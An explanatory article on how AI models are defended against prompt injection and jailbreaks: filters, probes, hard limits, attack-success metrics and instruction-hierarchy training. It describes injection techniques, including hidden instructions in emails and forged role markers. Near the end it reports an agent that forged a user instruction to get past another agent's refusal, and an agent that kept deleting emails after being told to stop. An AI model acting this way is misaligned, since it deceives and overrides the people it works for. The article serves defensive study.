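# Resisting manipulation: what to train into an AI model and what to put around it

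## What does it mean to place resistance in the model or around it?

Resistance to manipulation is the ability of an AI system to keep to its permitted task when someone feeds it text meant to make it do something else. These systems run on large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some manipulators are users who want help that the developer has forbidden, such as help building a weapon. Others plant instructions in a web page, an email or a file that a model may read while working for somebody else. Developers can train the model itself to refuse or ignore such text, or they can surround the model with software that controls what it reads, writes and does.

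### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation. Training sets the weights, first on large amounts of general text and then on conversations, so that the model learns to play the role of the assistant in a dialogue. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists the other roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, user messages from the person using it, and tool messages from other programs. A company's standing instructions, placed before the conversation, are usually called the system prompt.

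All of this reaches the model as one sequence, with special markers showing where each part begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the markers also rank the parts by authority, so that a system prompt outranks a user and a tool's output should inform the model without commanding it. But nothing in the model's architecture enforces these ranks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the typed text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it processes every token in the same way, and David C thinks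 it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the problem. Telephone engineers once faced a similar problem. Callers could control the network by whistling into the handset, until a 1980s standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, as *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of a passage outweighed its marker. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers (system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant, tool). They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, usually by scoring them, to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning scored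 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text. The gardening test used a single small model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others when they put text written in the style of a user under a tool marker.

### Two threats

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in content a model reads, meant to make it do something its user did not ask for. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected when people used the term for jailbreaks. Willison (2024) describes prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's safety training. Usage still varies. Ye and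 colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection if the user's text imitates a higher-ranking source, and Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, define a jailbreak broadly enough to include any input that gets a model past its safety mechanisms.

The distinction between prompt injections and jailbreaks matters for defence because the user's role differs. The user is the victim of a prompt injection and will gladly help stop it if asked. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so asking them to confirm an action achieves nothing. A successful jailbreak also usually does its damage in the answer itself, which software that controls where data may go can't prevent. The worst prompt injections, by contrast, need the model to take an action.

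Models act through tools, which are programs that do things like fetch a page or send an email. The developer lists the available tools in the conversation. To use one, the model writes a message addressed to it, called a tool call. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. A model that works in this loop, taking several steps on someone's behalf, is called an agent.

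### An inbox with one bad email

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can search the mailbox, read messages and send them. One of the morning's forty messages is from a stranger and contains an instruction, invisible on screen, for any AI assistant to forward the week's internal messages to an outside address. The assistant calls its reading tool, and all forty messages enter the model's context. The model then writes either a summary or a call to the sending tool.

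Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign of such emails, analysed by the security company Barracuda. The messages contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a subtler example. Outside researchers had sent the company an email, written like routine correspondence about a restructuring, which claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to pass on an employee's details. In testing, the email worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

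A defence can act at six points as the data flow from the mailbox to the outside world.

| Place | What does the work | What it has to go on in the inbox case |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A classifier that scores text before the model reads it | The email, often without the employee's request |
| Trained disposition | The model's own weights | The request and all forty emails, in one stream |
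| Activation probe | A small classifier attached to the model | The model's internal activity as it reads |
| Output filter | A classifier that scores the answer | The finished summary |
| Filter on proposed actions | A classifier or second model that checks tool calls | The call to the sending tool, and ideally the request |
| Hard limit | Ordinary software with fixed rules | Plain facts, such as the recipient's address |

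An input filter trained on many crude injections will probably flag the stranger's paragraph before the model reads it, and the application can then withhold the message. Simple code can also strip hidden elements and invisible characters before an AI system receives the text, as Barracuda recommends. The restructuring email is harder to catch. According to OpenAI, such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. David C similarly warns that attackers can evade lists of forbidden phrases by endless rewording. Filters can also easily block legitimate email. Office email consists largely of requests ("please send this on to accounts by Friday"), so a classifier without access to what the employee asked for has little basis for telling a colleague's request from a planted one. A strict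 filter would also hold back the IT department's bulletin quoting last week's attack.

**In the weights.** A model with the right disposition treats the paragraph as part of what it has to summarise, and perhaps mentions that one message contains a suspicious instruction. Developers train this as an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that decides which instruction wins in a conflict. In the Model Spec, OpenAI puts tool outputs and quoted text at the very bottom, with no authority unless someone higher up lends them some. The exception matters for honest use. An employee may well write "do what the checklist in the HR email asks", and a model that ignored every instruction found in an email would be useless for the job. (OpenAI has since replaced this version: OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz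 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two and found them philosophically and practically similar.)

A model trained to resist manipulation has an advantage over a filter that sees only the email, because the model sees both the user's request and the email. To use that advantage, it has to keep track of who wrote what, and the gardening experiment suggests that models do this badly. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can also resist just because the planted text resembles attacks from its training. That protects the inbox only until somebody writes a new kind of email. Vague requests also make it easier for a planted instruction to pass as part of the task, so OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against telling an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed". Even so, training seems to provide most of the protection at present,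 at least in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to make the assistant leak a conversation's secrets fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, though the company gives no rate.

An activation probe, which monitors the model's internal state as it reads, might detect when the model's trained disposition to resist manipulation is about to fail. If the model internally represents the stranger's paragraph as the employee's own words, the probe's score rises and the software can halt the run. Ye and colleagues tested this link on 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe showed the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% of the time when it showed the most. The score was available before the model wrote its first token. This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant, but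 weaker evidence that it would work as an alarm. A harmless email phrased like a user's request could well raise the same score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the assistant stops. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

An output filter examines the summary after the model writes it. In this example it finds nothing wrong, because the summary can be accurate and polite while the forwarding happens in a separate tool call. The filter is more relevant if the attacker wants to change the summary itself. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action changing a supplier's payment details. To catch that, the filter would need to know whether the supplier had really changed banks, and treating every such notice as suspect would hide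 the genuine ones. Output filters are better suited to jailbreaks, where the forbidden material has to appear in the answer. Constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains from written rules about allowed and disallowed content, check both the user's input and the model's output for such material.

Checking a model's proposed action before it happens is easier than filtering text. Suppose an employee asks for a summary, but a stranger's email leads the model to propose sending internal messages to an unknown address. A filter can detect that the action doesn't match the request without reading the email. OpenAI includes this kind of check in dots, its always-on agents, along with rules that users set and a protected workspace for each agent (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). The filter can still miss harmful actions or block legitimate ones. If it is a language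 model that reads the email, the email may mislead it too. If it sees only the latest request, it may block a legitimate forward because it missed last month's standing instruction to copy outside lawyers on anything about a merger.

If every other defence fails and the model calls the sending tool, a hard limit in ordinary software can still stop the message, however the email is worded, because the limit does not interpret wording. The simplest version is to give the summarising assistant no sending tool. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), a vendor's account of software that connects AI assistants to a mailbox, describes removing tools instead of guarding them, and refusing recipients according to where the address was seen. David C passes on a more general rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes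 text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger would be allowed to do. The rule is attractive, but nearly every inbox contains mail from strangers, so an assistant that followed it strictly would hardly ever be allowed to send anything.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to deceive the worker anyway, so it uses software to cap the refunds. Engineers decide where to put such caps using source–sink analysis, which pairs each entry point for untrusted text with each action that could do damage. A cap limits only the damage its designer foresaw. For example, a list of approved recipients doesn't stop the agent from including a false line in the summary or forwarding messages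 to an approved mailbox that the attacker already controls.

### Clear cases and mixed ones

As a rough test, a defence lies around the model if it would still work after the planted text had completely persuaded the model, and in the model if it would not. A trained refusal is therefore in the model. Withholding a sending tool is a defence around it. So are the filters on inputs, outputs and actions, because a separate program decides what to block, though that program can also make mistakes.

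A system prompt depends on the model's training, even though the developer writes it without changing the weights. A line such as "never forward internal messages" is just more text in the model's input, and it works to the extent that training has disposed the model to obey it. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, objects that this puts the control and the actor in the same place. Lambert's cases involve no attacker. In one, a Meta employee's agent went on deleting her emails after she had told it to stop. Marking off untrusted content, for instance with tags around each email, also depends on training to have any effect on the model. David C cites Microsoft's finding that such marking makes injection harder.

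Required confirmation is mixed in another way, since it relies on both software and a person's judgment. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Egbon (2026) advises readers not to let the assistant send email without their approval. OpenAI has built a version of this into ChatGPT. When a check detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, the product either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The software requires an answer whatever the email contains, but the person answering may be busy or may already have been deceived by the same email.

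The activation probe falls between the two groups. It passes the test because it is a separate program that can stop a model the email has already fooled. But it relies entirely on the model's own processing, so it can miss anything that processing doesn't register, and a developer who retrains the model has to check whether the old probe still works.

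## How is resistance measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Developers usually report resistance as an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the attacker gets what was sought. This rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts individual attempts or scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of prompt injection against the model as a coding agent. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Overall, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios, about a third. Anthropic published both figures, but a company that wanted to look safe could have published only the lower one, or a competitor could have quoted only the higher one.

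Neither number means much without the conditions of the test. Readers need to know the type of threat, because a persuasive user may still manipulate a model that ignores planted instructions. They also need to know the surface, which is the environment where the attack appears, such as a code repository, a web page, or a graphical interface that the model operates by looking at the screen. The same model failed on 3.7% of attempts in a browser test that used attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. The other conditions are the number of attempts, whether the provider's filters were running, and who or what judged success. Developers don't always report these conditions. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 included prompt injection scores but did not break them down by surface.

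### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so that one outcome tells us nothing about the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 1% rate is therefore not very reassuring if the attacker can automate the attempts or plant the same text where a hundred agents will read it.

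Real attempts aren't independent, though. At 0.56% per attempt and 200 attempts, the formula predicts a success in 67% of Anthropic's coding scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but the attacker succeeded in only 13. VentureBeat quotes an earlier Anthropic report in which one model failed on 17.8% of single attempts. At that rate, the formula makes a breach practically certain by the 200th attempt, but the actual breach rate was 78.6%. The likely reason is that some targets are easier to breach than others. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the targets and no chance on the other half, the average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of targets.

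Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observed this effect directly in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and sampled 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's choice of words more random. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness, because the successes were spread over more requests. Two models with the same single-answer success rate can therefore differ a good deal in how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying.

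Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal will make a better attempt the tenth time than the first, so the formula's risk estimate will be too low. But in a live product, repeated failures may get the attacker noticed and banned. Measuring success at several attempt counts is safer than extrapolating from one.

Researchers have sometimes compared attacks that had very different numbers of chances to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first could pick the best of 392 answers per request and the second had only one. They also put 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the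 study that supplied the requests had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 the same 50 plain requests 100 times each, at a common default setting rather than an extreme one. One of their judges, a language model that scored the answers, found no harmful help after one try but found it on half the requests after 100. An informal reading by hand put the share after 100 tries at 42%. Llama 2 is small and old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but they do show that one refusal is weak evidence of what a model will do when asked again.

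### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, so it is a good way to check that a new model still resists those attacks. In an adaptive test, people or programs design attacks against a particular defence and revise them when they fail. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* to break twelve published defences, some trained into models and others built around them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

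Fixed lists of attacks overstate security because developers have had time to train on those attacks or similar ones, and a model may recognise the wording. Lists also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI filtered one public jailbreak set to remove the items that all its models handled safely, and Anthropic retired an injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

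A list of attacks can also distort comparisons between models if the attacks were written to beat some of those models and not others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker programs instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts in its static test, so those models score worse on them than a newer model does. To find out whether the new model had learned more than the style of its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. That check is sensible, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who had studied it. OpenAI also runs a separate test in which attackers adjust over several turns.

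Results from adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of injection scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. The human result alone would have made the model seem far safer than it was. Attackers may also have adapted to something other than the model under test. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacking program had practised on earlier models and then used the same methods on the new one. A low success rate applies only to the attackers used in the test, and better ones may succeed more often.

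In other respects adaptive tests are harsher than real life. Anthropic points out that its attackers could practise on the actual test scenarios and try many times, whereas most real attackers don't know the target system and risk detection with every attempt. The rate therefore doesn't predict how often incidents will occur. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same caution about OpenAI's percentages, which measure successes in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

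Even a score of zero has a margin of error. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, a true failure rate of about 2% could still occasionally produce this result. But attackers look for weak scenarios rather than sampling at random.

The model may also notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of a recent Claude model's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a choice. cheema objects that the company hardly estimates how the behaviour changed. These audits were not injection tests, so the 43% figure should not be applied to injection tests. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured resistance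 will be too high.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A simple program can detect whether many prompt injections succeeded by checking whether, for example, an email was sent or a file was deleted. Anthropic's browser test works this way. Jailbreaks are harder to score because the scorer has to judge whether an answer gives real help. Researchers leave this to software because there are thousands of answers to read. The crudest programs search for phrases of refusal and count every answer without one as a successful jailbreak. Others are classifiers trained on human preferences, or language models with written scoring instructions.

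Nguyen and colleagues used three such judges to score the answers that eight jailbreak methods produced. One method, which translated requests into less widely spoken languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the tested models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. One can't correct for this by assuming that the language model is always the strictest judge, because on another method it counted 37% of answers as successes and the classifier counted none.

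Judges that researchers regard as serious disagree less, but still enough to matter. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set, of 400 answers, the best judge was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The second set contained 330 answers without a refusal, of which humans had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench, a judge that gives one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successes were successes according to the human labels.

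Mu's percentages imply that JailbreakBench counted 85 successes, of which 55 were real, and missed another 18. Its total is fairly close to the true 73 because the two kinds of error partly cancel, which might not happen with a different model or attack. The human labels have limits too. Annotators sometimes disagreed on the first set, both sets are in English, and each comes from a team that also built one of the judges. JADES did best on both sets, including the one its developers did not help create, which makes its lead more believable.

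Chouldechova and colleagues work out what uneven errors do to a comparison. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − a)

If attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, a judge that is 80% accurate on both can still report different success rates. On the first system, it might count 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it might count 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, although the two are equally safe.

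When a defence is strong, a is close to zero, and the formula gives a measured rate close to the judge's false alarm rate. A judge that counts 4% of failed attacks as successes therefore can't confirm a success rate of 0.5%. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one success on about 63% of targets after 100 tries at each, even if the model never gives any help. To confirm a rate below the judge's false alarm rate, somebody has to read the answers it marked as successes.

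Some tests label acceptable requests as harmful, so a model can be scored as unsafe for answering them. In the set of 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline.

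### Comparisons between companies

Companies rarely test one another's models under equal conditions. For one injection benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may run filters that would make those models look more resistant. The choice of attacks may have had the opposite effect. The attacks came from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Participants made over 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Anthropic warns that one Google model's scores are not directly comparable, because that model had been a target in the competition.

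The same model can score differently on two versions of one benchmark. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's report, which used 1,130 of the competition's attacks, and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's, which used 1,810 from a longer period. A gap of a few points between two companies' reports is therefore no basis for choosing a supplier. Differences within one table are more reliable, as long as its rows were measured under the same conditions.

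### The other figure a defence needs

An attack success rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the defence also blocks, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. The same applies to refusals trained into a model. Anthropic tested four models on a set of malicious coding requests and a set of sensitive but permitted ones. The model that refused the most malicious requests (92%) succeeded on only 92% of the permitted ones. Another refused 89% of the malicious requests and succeeded on 99.8% of the permitted ones. Most developers would probably prefer the second model, even though its refusal rate is lower.

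These false positives weigh most heavily when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them seek forbidden help. Its filter catches 95 of the 100. What happens to everyone else depends on the false positive rate:

| Harmless requests blocked | Number per day | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
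| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

At a 1% false positive rate, reviewers would read more than a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one, and a rule that suspended accounts after one block would mostly punish honest people. Improving this ratio requires a lower false positive rate, because catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would hardly change it.

False positives become a problem for agents at lower rates, because a filter may check every step. If it wrongly stops 1% of harmless tool calls, and the errors are independent, a job with 50 harmless calls has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once.

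Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. At 0.01%, a tester should expect one error in 10,000 harmless requests, so they can't distinguish an excellent filter from a mediocre one with a few hundred examples. The examples also have to resemble ordinary traffic. Developers often test on borderline requests, such as Anthropic's permitted security tasks, where mistakes are easiest to find, so the measured rate will usually be much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

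## How are models trained to resist manipulation, and how well do they?

Developers train models to resist manipulation during the stage that teaches them to act as assistants. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights so that it reproduces sample answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can teach a model which instruction to follow when two sources conflict, but someone has to decide which source is right and produce enough examples of such conflicts.

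### The ranking of 2024

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed training models to prioritize instructions by their source. Models at the time often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from a user or a stranger. The researchers compared this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Their ranking put system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and finally tool output.

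The researchers also classed lower-ranked instructions as aligned or misaligned with the ones above them. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman, a user's request to speak in Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. An order to sell a car for $1 is misaligned. So is a question about the equations of fluid flow, which doesn't contradict the system prompt but is unrelated to selling cars. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can carry on without it, and refuse if it can't.

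To teach the aligned cases, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For misaligned cases, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

The researchers were stricter with translation and summarising tasks, because a translator should translate an order that appears in the text rather than obey it. To produce sample answers, they gave a model an extra reminder to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the model obeyed the injected instructions anyway and trained on the remaining answers without the reminder, so the trained model behaved as if the reminder were always there. For web browsing, they rewarded a second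 language model for writing injections that confused the first, and they treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned. That rule is too strict for an employee who wants an assistant to follow the checklist in an HR email, and the researchers identified it as something to refine.

Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing it with a version fine-tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to prompts that try to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, rose by more than 30%. Stating the ranking in a system prompt helped much less than training. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system prompt, such as whether it had access to a browser. The researchers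 expected powerful attacks to keep working. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but developers still use the ranking and the idea of training on manufactured conflicts.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI published a new set of training tasks for the hierarchy in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking exactly, with developer messages now between system and user messages. One starts with every possible answer and lets each rank in turn narrow the choice. If B is the set of answers that the higher ranks still allow, and C is the set that would satisfy the next rank, then

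new B = B ∩ C if the two sets have at least one answer in common; otherwise B stays as it was

Suppose the developer wants a PIN kept secret. If a user asks for Spanish, the model chooses among Spanish answers that don't contain the PIN. A request for the PIN itself has no effect, because the developer has ruled out every answer that contains it.

Taken literally, this rule would let many prompt injections through. "Summarise my inbox" doesn't forbid the assistant to forward the messages as well, so a planted order to forward them doesn't conflict with the user's request, and B and C overlap. The model has to infer a limit that the user never stated. The 2024 definition works better here because it counts an unrelated instruction as misaligned, and the 2025 Model Spec avoids the problem by giving tool output no authority.

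OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (Guo et al., 2026) describes three problems with straightforward reinforcement learning on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked messages. First, a model may break a rule because the rule is hard to follow, not because it followed a lower-ranked message instead. In one example from the paper, the system prompt bans the word "pixel" and a user asks for its definition. The model writes about a "picture element" for several paragraphs and then slips into "pixels per inch". Punishing that answer teaches the model to be careful with words but not which messages take priority. Second, the right response to many conflicts is a matter of opinion, so a judge model has to score the responses, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Third, a model can collect rewards through a shortcut. If refusing is always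 the right answer in training conversations about passwords, the model learns to refuse whenever it sees a password.

Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks simple enough for a short script to grade. A system or developer message might require the word "kiwi" in every answer, require valid JSON (a data format that software can check), or forbid the model to reveal a PIN. Harder tasks combine up to six such rules, or ask the model to find the latest city name in a message and print it in a fixed form. The researchers also added harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, so that a model could not succeed by simply refusing. In one, the higher-ranked message gives a password and adds that it is not confidential, so a model that withholds it fails.

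A language model wrote most of this material, including the grading scripts. It also wrote a few answers that should pass and a few that should fail, and the researchers kept a task only if its script graded these answers correctly. They then reviewed the tasks by hand. The attacker could write only the lower-ranked message, because the scripts had to remain valid whatever the attacker wrote. The tasks also had to stay easy under attack; otherwise, an attacker could win by turning a small counting exercise into one with thousands of words.

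The attacks came from a model without safety training, which worked in a loop during the reinforcement learning:

1. The attacker reads the higher-ranked instruction and drafts a message meant to make the other model break it.
2. A tool puts the draft into the conversation, obtains an answer from the current version of the model in training, and reports whether the grading script passed it.
3. The attacker revises the draft and tries again until it stops or uses up its allowance.
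4. The model in training answers the final draft several times, and the script's scores determine how its weights change.

The attacker's own weights never changed, but its attacks still became harder, since it was working against an opponent that kept improving. Guo and colleagues mixed in ordinary work, such as writing and using tools, to protect the model's other abilities. They applied the method to GPT-5-Mini, with these results:

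| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Tasks on which adaptive human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test, share resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test, share resisted | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages, share resolved correctly | 86% | 86% |
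| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' preferences in style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The figures from human attackers are the most convincing of these, because the attackers revised their attacks as they went and had money at stake. OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and type of task. Everyone who beat a combination split its bounty, so the hardest combinations paid each winner the most and nobody gained by sharing a trick. The workers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, and still succeeded about a third as often.

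More surprisingly, the training also made the model better at declining harmful requests. The exercises dealt with words, formats and PINs, and the researchers excluded jailbreaks because a script can't grade them. Guo and colleagues suggest that when the system prompt contains a safety policy, a harmful request is just another lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If so, a developer has to supply the policy to get the full benefit. It is less clear how well the training transferred to prompt injection, because the perfect score came from a fixed list of attacks that OpenAI assembled itself, and the gain on the public test was only three points.

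The model's scores on science and mathematics tests barely changed, but people who use it for ordinary conversation might notice the declines in the last two rows of the table. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, while OpenAI's shorter account lists the same numbers under the heading "No capability regressions". When the researchers left out the exercises against refusing, average resistance rose by 1.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests that resemble conflicts fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

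Training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages. When the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low but rose as its training continued.

### Marking instructions and data differently

All of this training relies on role markers, which carried less weight than style in Ye and colleagues' experiments. One remedy is to change how the model receives its input. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues add a second list of numbers that stands for the role:

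input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

A role embedding then marks every word of a tool's output as tool output, not just the start. An attacker can imitate a user's style but can't type a role embedding, because the surrounding software assigns it. Wallace and colleagues had named specialised embeddings of this kind as a possible next step. The model still has to learn what the embedding means, and nothing in the arithmetic stops it from being influenced by a persuasive sentence marked as tool output. The method therefore gives training a more reliable signal, but it doesn't create the hard separation between instructions and data that parameterised queries give a database.

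Other researchers keep the ordinary input and make the training sharper. In StruQ, Chen and colleagues trained models to ignore every instruction in the part of the input reserved for data, where Wallace and colleagues' models follow the ones that fit. Its successor, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to the same poisoned input. The good answer does what the legitimate instruction asked, and the bad one obeys the injection. A common method for learning from such pairs, direct preference optimisation, minimises

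loss = −log σ(β × (G − H))

G measures how much more likely the good answer has become since training began, as the logarithm of its current probability divided by its starting probability. H is the same measure for the bad answer. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between G and H counts. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to write, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows it only the good answer.

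*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this approach to five ranks and makes the loss depend on the severity of a violation. An ordinary loss does not distinguish between a tool overriding the platform's safety rules and a small breach lower in the hierarchy, although the first does far more damage. Going from three ranks to five also increases the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten, and a model needs practice with each pair.

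These methods have not held up well against people who study them. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve defences, including StruQ and a version of SecAlign from Meta.

Training of this kind also makes mislabeled text more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn some trust in ranks even from data not designed to teach it, because in most recorded conversations the assistant follows the system prompt. The model gives text more influence once software has labeled it as privileged. The ChatInject attack exploits this by forging role markers inside a tool's output, and Phantom does something similar in documents that a model retrieves.

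Forged instructions can also come from another AI agent. Anthropic found a case while monitoring internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in 2026. One agent had refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent and not from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with an opening message that gave the user's name, claimed to be the user's own instruction, and told the agent not to ask for confirmation again. The user had written only "post". Fable 5.1 noted in its reasoning that the new agent might take an opening message as coming from the user. A separate check on its actions blocked the command, and Anthropic found workarounds of this sort in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The first agent had applied the hierarchy correctly, but the new one had no way to do so because its instructions were falsely labeled as the user's.

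### Training against automated attackers

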